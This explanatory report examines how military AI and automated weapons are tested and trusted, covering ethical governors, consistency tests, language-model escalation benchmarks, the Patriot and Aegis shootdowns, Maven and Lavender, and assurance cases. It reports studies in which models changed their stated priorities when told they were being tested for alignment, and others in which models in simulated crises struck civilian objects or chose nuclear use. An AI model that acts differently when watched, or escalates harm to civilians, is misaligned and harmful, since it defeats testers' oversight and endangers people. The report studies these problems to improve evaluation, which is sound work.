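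Like the run-time assurance systems used in aircraft, the governor is a fairly simple checker with a veto, and engineers can inspect its rules. Its weakness is that it applies those rules to whatever the sensors report, so if the vehicle aid has labelled a farmer's pickup as a military vehicle, the governor will work as designed and still apply the rules for military vehicles. Someone must also give it numbers for military value and tolerable harm, which the law does not supply. Arkin's group demonstrated a prototype in simulated missions, but no armed force appears to have said publicly that it has fielded one.

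*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes a narrower approach called minimally-just autonomy, in which a weapon would block only the most clearly wrong attacks, such as those on protected symbols and sites or on people who are surrendering. Testers could measure this much more easily, by counting how many red crosses the weapon recognises. An unscrupulous enemy would paint red crosses on its lorries, so commanders would have to decide whether anyone may override the block.

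### ASIMOV and ethical difficulty

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* (ASIMOV) programme aims to measure both how ethically difficult a mission is and how well a system behaves on it. Difficulty matters because a drone that never harms a civilian over empty desert has shown little about how it would behave near civilians. The programme is meant to give testers a common language for both measurements. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach.

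Before any trial, Arkin's team, which includes engineers from Lockheed Martin, scores the difficulty of a type of mission and the capability of the weapon. The capability score is based on design documents and test records. The team then runs many variants of the mission in simulation and scores what the weapon does.

The results go into an assurance case, whose top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. The team divides this into claims about the Pentagon's five AI principles, and divides those again until it reaches claims that observations can support directly. For each principle, the weapon receives an "Autonomous Readiness Level". Under "responsible", for example, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mark percentage improvements. A letter after the number can mark conduct beyond legal requirements,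 such as deliberately accepting a disadvantage to reduce civilian harm.

Separating law from ethics is useful because some lawful attacks are still bad choices. Arkin and colleagues mention child soldiers, whom troops may legally shoot in self-defence even if they have another option. But it is hard to say what a 20 per cent improvement on legality would be, and a commander who sees only a number and a letter cannot tell which kind of case the weapon gets wrong.

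The paper describes a method but reports no test results, and DARPA does not appear to have published any benchmark scores from the programme. Peggy Wu, a researcher at the contractor RTX, told The New Republic that a first step towards self-reflection would be for a machine to recognise that it could have done something else, but that working through the alternatives "explodes computationally really quickly".

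### Matching a trusted medic

Experts sometimes disagree about the right decision, for example when two casualties need the same surgeon and one of them caused the accident. DARPA (2022) started a programme called In the Moment for such cases. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that conventional evaluation requires people to agree on the correct answers. The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a trusted human decision-maker.

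To match a language model's decisions to a medic's values, researchers write triage scenarios in which each option reflects more or less of some attribute. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) used attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", meaning how far a patient's own conduct should count. Researchers score the medic on each attribute from her choices across many scenarios, then steer the model towards the same scores. Software such as *ALIGN* (2025) does this through the model's prompt.

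*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, provides the main results. It analysed responses from 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. Each participant saw the choices of several decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. Researchers had matched some of the decision-makers to the participant and deliberately mismatched others, and one was an unadjusted baseline.

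Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. When they had to hand decisions to either the matched system or the baseline, they picked the matched one 85 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. Participants could not keep the decision for themselves, which a real medic might prefer to do.

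A more serious problem is that people may trust a system because it shares their faults. One of the attributes, "affiliation focus", is how much someone favours patients from their own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. If a medic who favours her own unit uses a system that does the same, she may well trust it more, and it may break the law more often. Matching a system to a person can therefore make its conduct predictable to that person without making it right. DARPA's word "trusted" also does not specify who chose the medic or why.

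Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the programme's second phase moves to cybersecurity.

### Legal weapon reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Legal reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

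For a machine-learning-enabled weapon, the last question depends heavily on test results. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged only for a given task and a given user. Reviewers could therefore approve an armed drone for use in desert without civilian traffic but forbid its use in towns. They would need separate test scores for each setting, and the law does not specify what share of attacks may hit the wrong vehicle.

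*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* treats rigorous testing and legal review before deployment as a single moral obligation, which makes sense because neither is worth much alone. A review covers only the version that lawyers examined, so retraining the model should prompt another review. Reviews are currently weak evidence for outsiders because the protocol does not require states to publish them, and states seldom do.

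### A consistency test with 200 pairs

Treating like cases alike is the easiest part of ethical conduct to measure. Suppose testers write 200 strike scenarios in two versions each, changing one morally irrelevant detail, such as the name of the village. The drone's software answers "strike" or "hold fire" to each version. If its answer changes in 30 pairs, it is consistent in 85 per cent of them. With a sample of this size, the true rate could easily be from 79 to 89 per cent.

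Software that always answers "strike" would score 100 per cent, even if lawyers and commanders had agreed that the right answer was "strike" in 40 pairs and "hold fire" in the other 160.

| | Software under test | Always "strike" | Always "hold fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same answer twice | 170 | 200 | 200 |
| Both answers right | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| Both answers wrong | 10 | 160 | 40 |
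| One right, one wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all 400 answers that are right | 87.5% | 20% | 80% |

The least consistent software is the best of the three, but consistency still matters because it limits how often a system can be right. When both versions of a case have the same right answer and only two answers are possible, a system that changes its answer between them makes exactly one mistake. If *c* is the share of consistent pairs, the share of right answers cannot exceed (1 + *c*)/2, which is 92.5 per cent here. Testers can calculate this limit even when nobody agrees on the right answers, as long as people agree that the detail that differs between the versions should not matter.

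Testers should also ask each question twice without changing anything. If 20 of 200 answers change anyway, the village name probably explains only about ten of the 30 changes, and the rest are noise. The direction of the changes matters too. If the software switched to "strike" for one group's villages in 25 of the 30 pairs and for the other group's in only five, chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 3,000 tests, so the software would probably be treating the first group's farmers unfairly.

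A second set of pairs should differ in a detail that changes the right answer, such as whether there are children beside the lorry. Software that always answers "strike" would fail every one of these pairs. People have to decide which details belong in which set, and they sometimes disagree. A pickup's colour is normally irrelevant, but it matters if intelligence reports say that the target drives a white one.

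### Language models in military scenarios

Language models have been strikingly unstable in tests of this kind. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 expert-written scenarios. In about half of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model recommends one of five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

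A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The share ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Gemini, the most consistent model in these crises, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, which illustrates that consistency alone is weak evidence of ethical conduct.

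The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of cases for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may be fair, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample of answers about China, a quarter cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

The fixed list of answers probably accounts for some of the instability. In a smaller check, models that could answer "none of the above" did so for 19 per cent of escalation prompts, so the list had sometimes forced them to choose between options they would not have recommended. Jensen and colleagues also have no human baseline, and nobody knows how often a general would give the same answer to the same question on five different days. A user could get more repeatable answers by lowering the randomness setting, but the repeated answer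 might be a bad one.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports a cleaner test, from outside the military, of whether irrelevant detail changes a model's advice. Seven models advised on high-stakes decisions in which the same probabilities were presented as either gains or losses, much as a surgeon might speak of a 90 per cent chance of survival or a 10 per cent chance of death. The category of advice changed with the presentation in 32.4 per cent of cases. Most of these changes were of degree, and reversals from yes to no were rare.

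Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He tested all 32 combinations of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

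With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, with a drop in every model. The models' apparent priorities changed as well. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The shift came mainly because success and public support counted for less. Chupilkin found no clear general increase in the weight given to civilian victims.

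This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a model's priorities well enough for what Roff and Danks call thick trust. Chupilkin measured the sort of trade-offs that would help a soldier predict behaviour in new situations, and one sentence changed them. A model could also pass an ethics test and then act on different priorities in a headquarters. The scenarios were very simple, the sentence was unusually blunt, and the result does not show that any model was trying to deceive. Testers can run the same scenarios with and without signs of a test and report the difference.

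Consistency within a single mission matters too. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and scored the models' choice of targets with measures based on humanitarian law. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average harm to civilians that the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones on Drinkall's scale, so a short test would have made them look more restrained than they were. These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but testers can reuse the measures.

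Other studies of escalation differ in their results. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), wording that stressed losses made models more willing to gamble in geopolitical scenarios, but they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through nuclear crises, announcing a move and then choosing an action that could differ from it. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the norm against nuclear use did not restrain the models, and under pressure they reduced their violence but never made concessions. Escalation rates evidently depend heavily on the options and scenario that models are given, so officials should not apply a published rate to their own system.

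Earlier studies used models that have since been replaced. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 wargame in which models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis, and none de-escalated. Another 2024 study, by Shrivastava and colleagues, found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decision, a problem that persists in newer models.

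### What officers say they want

Ethical conduct would matter less to adoption if soldiers cared only about whether a system works. Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), which shares its title with Roff and Danks's article, reports survey experiments with US officers. In such experiments, researchers randomly vary the features of a hypothetical system to estimate how much each feature affects people's willingness to work with it.

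The officers were generally doubtful about teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how well they thought it would accomplish the mission and protect civilians, and regulatory oversight. A programme that gives officers only a detection rate therefore leaves out other factors that they say affect their trust.

Survey answers may not predict behavior, as the army aviators' questionnaires showed. Like the West Point cadets, the officers were responding to descriptions they could not check. A reassuring sentence about regulators could raise their trust whether or not any regulator had looked at the system.

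## What Patriot, Aegis, Maven and Lavender show

Combat shows what happens when crews depend on a weapon, rather than what officers say in surveys would earn their trust. The most detailed public accounts concern Patriot and Aegis, two US air-defence systems whose crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. At the time, both systems ran on rules written by engineers, not on machine learning. Governments have published much less about Project Maven, a US drone-imagery programme, or Lavender, an Israeli system that journalists say uses machine learning to pick out people as targets.

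### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

The US Army has used Patriot since 1984. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by comparing its flight path and other features with written criteria. An operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft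 should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The inquiry found many contributing causes:

- Engineers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
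- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms.

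The inquiry concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been heading for their radar. But nobody had taught the crew how to weigh that danger against the chance of a false alarm.

FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry calls them fully trained. Both can be true, because a crew can complete a course that omits what they most need to know.

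### What the tests had shown

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

The difficulty was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the board examined, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If every sortie had been visible to each of the roughly 60 Patriot units, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. By the calculation used for acceptance tests, testers would have needed about three million error-free trials to be 95 per cent confident that the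 rate was below one in a million.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate also depends on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Two of 41,000 friendly sorties ended in a Patriot shootdown, or about 0.005 per cent. But John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. A commander deciding whether to let the crews fire needs both figures.

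Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had already revealed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Finding the problem did not take millions of trials. Software upgrades did not fully correct it, and information about it did not reach operator training or the crews' procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but no one tested whether they could.

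The IFF problem was also already known. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems in air-defence systems' identification of friend and foe. The Defense Science Board says the IFF mode that was supposed to protect coalition aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board remained "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

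This is the clearest case in which teaching operators about known deficiencies might have saved lives. A crew who knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, and that friendly aircraft often failed to answer IFF signals, would have had a reason to hesitate, although they still would not have known which object on the screen the system had misidentified.

### The launchers on standby

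After the Tornado was lost, commanders looked for a way to double-check before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone readied them.

About a week later, radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker, and killed the pilot.

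Commanders had added a human decision, but the command used to carry it out prepared the launcher and, in automatic mode, also authorised the shot. Neither mode malfunctioned, and a test of the standby setting alone would probably have gone well, because it did stop the launchers from firing. To find the problem, testers would have had to give a busy officer a false track and see what he ordered.

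An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. This seems fair, at least for the order to ready the launchers. A safeguard that depends on crews remembering the system's current mode during what looks like a missile attack will sometimes fail.

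The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of use, because a ballistic missile can arrive before anyone gives permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the defended areas. If it had, stopping the system might have led to more deaths than the shootdowns did.

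*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. "Fixed" is too strong, because the Patriot commanders changed their oversight within days. But their improvised change helped cause the next shootdown, which supports the group's case for examining oversight arrangements earlier.

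### Better crews or better design?

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. It reasoned that largely automatic operation suited defense against a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that with IFF performing so poorly, even an experienced crew would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He blames a way of buying software in which engineers settle the design early and hear from users only near the end, when major changes are too expensive.

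The two shootdowns give each side some support. A crew taught about false alarms might have waited a little longer before firing at the Tornado. The false missile track behind the F/A-18 shootdown was harder to foresee. *Machine Failing* reports that it could appear when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, which a test of one battery could not have reproduced. If nobody had found that fault, operators could not have learned about it from a list.

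Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army's habits. The Army considered Patriot a great success in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and trained them less. An Army board later criticised the training for its "rote drills". Crews could pass these drills without ever having to decide whether the computer was wrong. The board also called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

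In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode, so he has some interest in showing that the accidents were predictable. He also draws on classified reports that outsiders cannot check. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that training the crews to trust the system contributed to the accidents, which makes his account more credible.

Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, and that the request to release the software mostly did not address the problems with operators. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote that year that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred when tests departed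 from the script.

### What carries over to machine learning

The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles and say what was wrong with them. Engineers could then tighten the criteria and work out which flight paths would no longer qualify. If a learned model had made the same mistake, investigators might not have found any criteria to read. Engineers could have added examples of descending Tornados to its training data, but they would have had to test the new version widely to find out what else had changed.

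A learned model might also have avoided mistaking a Tornado for a missile, because it could use subtle differences in radar returns that engineers would struggle to write down. The Patriot cases therefore do not show how often a machine-learning classifier would be wrong.

Patriot and Aegis are much better evidence about the people around a classifier than about the classifier itself. A crew sees a symbol on the screen whether a rule or a neural network put it there, and has the same minute to decide. In either case, test results can fail to make it into crew training, and false alarms are a problem when real targets are rare. Patriot also faced something like distribution shift, because its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit.

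### Aegis and the Iranian airliner

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job to Patriot, but the Navy uses it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET paper, compares the Navy's practice with the Army's. The table combines that comparison with Hawley's description of Patriot.

| | Army practice with Patriot | Navy practice with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
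| Choosing the level of automation | A few broad modes, with little chance to intervene selectively in automatic | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification, removing false tracks and firing |
| People | Two people in a van controlled engagements in 2003 | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system can do it |
| Written guidance | In 2002, automatic engagement was the default mode | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty |
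| Attitude taught | Trust the system | Responsibility lies with the sailors on watch |

The separate settings improve governability, because a captain can let Aegis identify aircraft automatically while requiring a person to approve every shot. But under the 1991 manual, sailors should suspect faulty IFF equipment and get other aircraft to check the contact, yet if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew following that instruction could easily have fired at the Tornado too.

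In the Aegis case, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

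Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew misread it under extreme stress. *Machine Failing* is more critical of the equipment. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work this out in their heads or on paper by comparing altitudes taken at different times. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems, had pressed the company to add this information.

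A mix-up over track numbers may also have misled the crew. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new number and attached its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. Sailors who asked about the airliner by its old number would have heard that it was descending. If this is right, every altitude in the computer was accurate, and a test that compared Aegis's data with the real position of each aircraft would have missed the fault.

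The tests before the disaster were not very demanding, and crews never had to find one enemy among ordinary airline traffic. Congress's auditors, in a report that appeared three weeks after the disaster but drew on earlier interviews, found that test threats came only from a predictable area. Other aircraft left that area shortly before each test event, so crews could work out when an attack was coming and roughly what it would be.

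The CSET comparison shows how two services can use similar automation differently, but it does not establish which approach is safer. It compares two shootdowns in one war with one shootdown 15 years earlier, and does not count how often either system faced an ambiguous aircraft. The Navy manual it quotes dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

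### Maven in snow

Real figures for Maven show the problem that the vehicle aid illustrates. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent in snow.

These are rounded figures in a news report, without a sample size or a description of the test. They also don't show whether Maven was missing tanks in snow (low recall) or labeling other objects as tanks (low precision). A limitation statement that confused the two would lead analysts to check for the wrong kind of error.

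The US military used Maven despite its low accuracy. Bloomberg reported that US Central Command had used AI that same month to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. This may have been reasonable, because deserts have little snow and a tool that finds six tanks in ten can still save an analyst time if she knows that it misses the other four.

One targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The increase is worrying because he may be spending less time looking at each target, but it may instead come from no longer having to copy coordinates between programs, in which case his judgement might not suffer at all. We can't tell which from the number of approvals, but testers could find out by inserting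 some wrong targets and counting how many he approves.

The Pentagon has since sharply raised the spending limit on its Maven contract with Palantir, which supplies the main software, and NATO bought a version of the system in 2025. No comparable accuracy figures for a later version appear to be public. The 2024 figures may not describe the current system, because engineers may have retrained the models on snowy images.

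### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The officers said the military approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found them about 90 per cent accurate. They said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

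According to these officers, a person reviewed each selection before a strike, but often for only about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Such a check could catch very few of the likely mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only the person's sex, without error, would remove those five names and lower the error rate from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent (95 of the remaining 995).

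The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently, in line with international law and its own rules. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the software and the records of individual strikes.

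If the officers' account is right, the sample check was a form of acceptance testing and had some value. If 270 of 300 selections were right, the true accuracy for similar selections would probably lie between about 86 and 93 per cent. But the officers also said that the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the threshold for counting someone as a militant. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the 90 per cent figure might no longer apply. The checkers also had to decide who really was a militant, perhaps from the same intelligence that Lavender had used.

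If the 90 per cent accuracy rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would be wrongly marked. Someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and a legal reviewer would need to know how many bystanders each strike was likely to kill.

A Patriot crew had about a minute because a missile might be on its way to kill them. Nothing in the officers' account suggests that most people on Lavender's list posed such an immediate threat, so headquarters could presumably have allowed more than 20 seconds. The military says instead that analysts examined each target independently, which it could support by publishing how long they took and how many selections they rejected.

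### What case reports cannot show

These cases are public because something went badly wrong or because someone talked to a journalist. Armed forces rarely publish near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot almost hitting friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but he gives no count. Without one, we can't tell whether the Army had plenty of warning before 2003 or whether the later accidents look more like bad luck.

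Successes are also hard to find, especially undramatic ones, because nobody writes an article about an operator who notices a wrong symbol and declines to fire. *Machine Failing* includes one success for comparison, involving planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. With advice from users, its developers fixed an overload within 12 hours, in an operation of 2,627 flights. This suggests that close contact between engineers and users helps, but it is a single mission with a planning tool, and part of the evidence comes from people who ran the project.

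Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often a system fails or how often its operators prevent a failure, or tell whether people would have done better without the system. A tired crew with an older radar might have shot down more aircraft in 2003, or let a ballistic missile through.

Official inquiries also tend to focus on the people nearest the accident. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain of the *Vincennes* in the Navy's 153-page report and none to RCA, which built Aegis. Someone who read only that report would naturally conclude that the remedy was a better captain. The same could happen with a machine-learning system if investigators record what the analyst accepted but do not keep the model version, the image it received and the warning on her screen.

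Case reports are better at showing how a failure can happen than how likely it is. Hawley similarly thinks people in his own field are good at predicting what kinds of error a system will provoke but very weak at predicting when or how often they will happen. Armed forces could better estimate how often errors happen by recording every occasion on which an operator overrules a system, along with a random sample of those on which the operator agrees, and later checking which decisions were right.

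## Combining test results with the other grounds for trust

An official deciding whether a unit may use the vehicle aid will probably have test scores, a report on switch-off drills, training records and a lawyer's opinion. She has to combine them into a release decision that specifies who may use the system, for what purpose and under what limits.

To combine test results with the other grounds for trust, an evaluator needs an argument that shows what each piece of evidence supports. She can't add up scores, because a detection rate and a legal opinion have no common unit. An average can also hide a serious failure. If a programme marked machine-learning aids out of ten on each of the four grounds, one with full marks for performance, operators' knowledge and ethical conduct would average 7.5 even if it scored zero on the fourth because nobody could switch it off.

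### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It begins with the claim that the official has to accept or reject. Its writers divide this claim into narrower ones until a test, record or review can support each directly, and they explain why the narrower claims together justify the broad one.

Programmes can easily neglect to explain how their evidence supports a claim. For example, a certificate shows that an analyst passed a course, but unless the course included snowy images, it doesn't support the claim that she will notice when the aid fails in snow.

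*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, would organize all the evidence about a system under explicit claims, from the origin of the training data to reports of cyber tests. Its three phases are preparing for assurance, establishing it, and maintaining it while the system is in service. The last phase is particularly important for machine learning, because an update or a change in the weather can make good evidence irrelevant.

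### A short case for the vehicle aid

Suppose a reconnaissance squadron wants to use version 4 of the aid. The top claim might be: "Trained analysts in this squadron can depend on version 4 to help them find vehicles in daylight drone imagery of snow-free farmland, so that they know where to look more closely." Each of the four grounds then supplies a sub-claim, here with invented evidence:

- Performance: in these conditions the aid marks at least 90 per cent of vehicles and at most 5 per cent of other objects. On images its developers had never seen, it marked 930 of 1,000 vehicles and 160 of 4,000 other objects, enough for 95 per cent confidence in each limit.
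- Governability: the squadron notices when conditions change and switches the aid off within ten minutes. Testers slipped snowy images into 60 ordinary shifts without warning, and the analysts switched it off in time on all 60. This gives 95 per cent confidence that they would fail on fewer than one shift in twenty.
- Operators' knowledge: every analyst with access knows when to doubt the aid. In the past six months, each has worked through a practice set at normal speed, accepting at most a quarter of the wrong outputs and rejecting at most a tenth of the right ones.
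- Ethically consistent conduct: the use is lawful, and the aid treats like cases alike. A military lawyer has approved it for directing analysts' attention. In 400 pairs of images showing the same pickup in two villages, its answer changed in 12 pairs, and the changes favoured neither village.

The conditions of use follow from what the evidence covers. Analysts may use the aid only in daylight, without snow on the ground, and with the camera that took the test images. No one may order a strike based only on a mark. The squadron must keep enough analysts to search the most urgent imagery by eye if it stops using the aid.

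The case also lists the events that suspend or withdraw approval:

- Snow settles, or the unit fits a different camera.
- The supplier changes the model. Approval covers version 4 only.
- An analyst's last practice test is more than six months old, in which case she loses access until she passes another.
- A commander wants to use the marks for something else, such as steering an armed drone.
- The aid misses more than 15 of the 100 vehicles in a monthly sample that people have searched without it.

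The limit of 15 misses a month will seldom cause a needless suspension, because an aid that still finds 93 per cent of vehicles will exceed it in well under 1 per cent of months. If the true figure has dropped to 80 per cent, the check has about an 87 per cent chance of showing the drop in the first month. A lower limit would catch the drop sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

Approval should be easier to suspend than to restore. A shift leader can sensibly be allowed to stop use of the aid at once, while only the official who approved it can allow its use again.

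Before signing, the official should look for flaws in the argument. She should check whether the 1,000 test vehicles included many pictures of the same few lorries, whether the analysts guessed that a drill was coming, and whether anyone has tried the aid in a dust storm. If no one has, she can exclude dust storms from the conditions of use instead of rejecting the aid, and sign for a narrower claim that the evidence supports.

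Another official might read the same case and refuse. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions of this problem with people involved in certifying civilian machinery. Ideally, auditors would reach the same verdict on a case, but objective acceptance criteria are hard to write, and judging a case takes expertise in both safety and data science. Suppliers may also want to hide the part of the argument that describes their model. A modular case allows this, but the official then has to trust whoever inspected the hidden part.

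### The four grounds compared

| | Performance | Governability | Operators' knowledge | Ethically consistent conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it claims | The system does its job well enough in stated conditions | People or safeguards can notice a fault and stop it in time | Operators know when to doubt the system and act on it | The system and its use keep to law and declared values, and like cases get like treatment |
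| Main evidence | Trials on unseen data and realistic missions | Timed stops, fault drills, tests of monitors | Over-reliance and under-reliance in realistic practice | Legal review, paired scenarios, tests of trade-offs |
| Who must hold it | Testers and the approving official | Operators, and whoever has authority to stop it | The people on shift | Commanders and lawyers, with some of it open to the public |
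| When it expires | The model, sensor, setting or enemy tactics change | The links, staffing or speed of the mission change | People leave or forget, or the system changes | The purpose, rules of engagement or model changes |
| How it typically fails | An average hides a bad condition | The stop works but comes too late | The warning never reaches the screen, or a busy operator skips the check | Reviewers approve one use and a unit adopts another |

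Some of the evidence stays valid much longer than the rest. A good test result can still hold after the squadron that first used the aid is gone, but the squadron's knowledge is lost when its analysts leave. A two-year approval with no other conditions would therefore last too long for some of the evidence and possibly end too soon for the rest.

### Can one ground make up for another?

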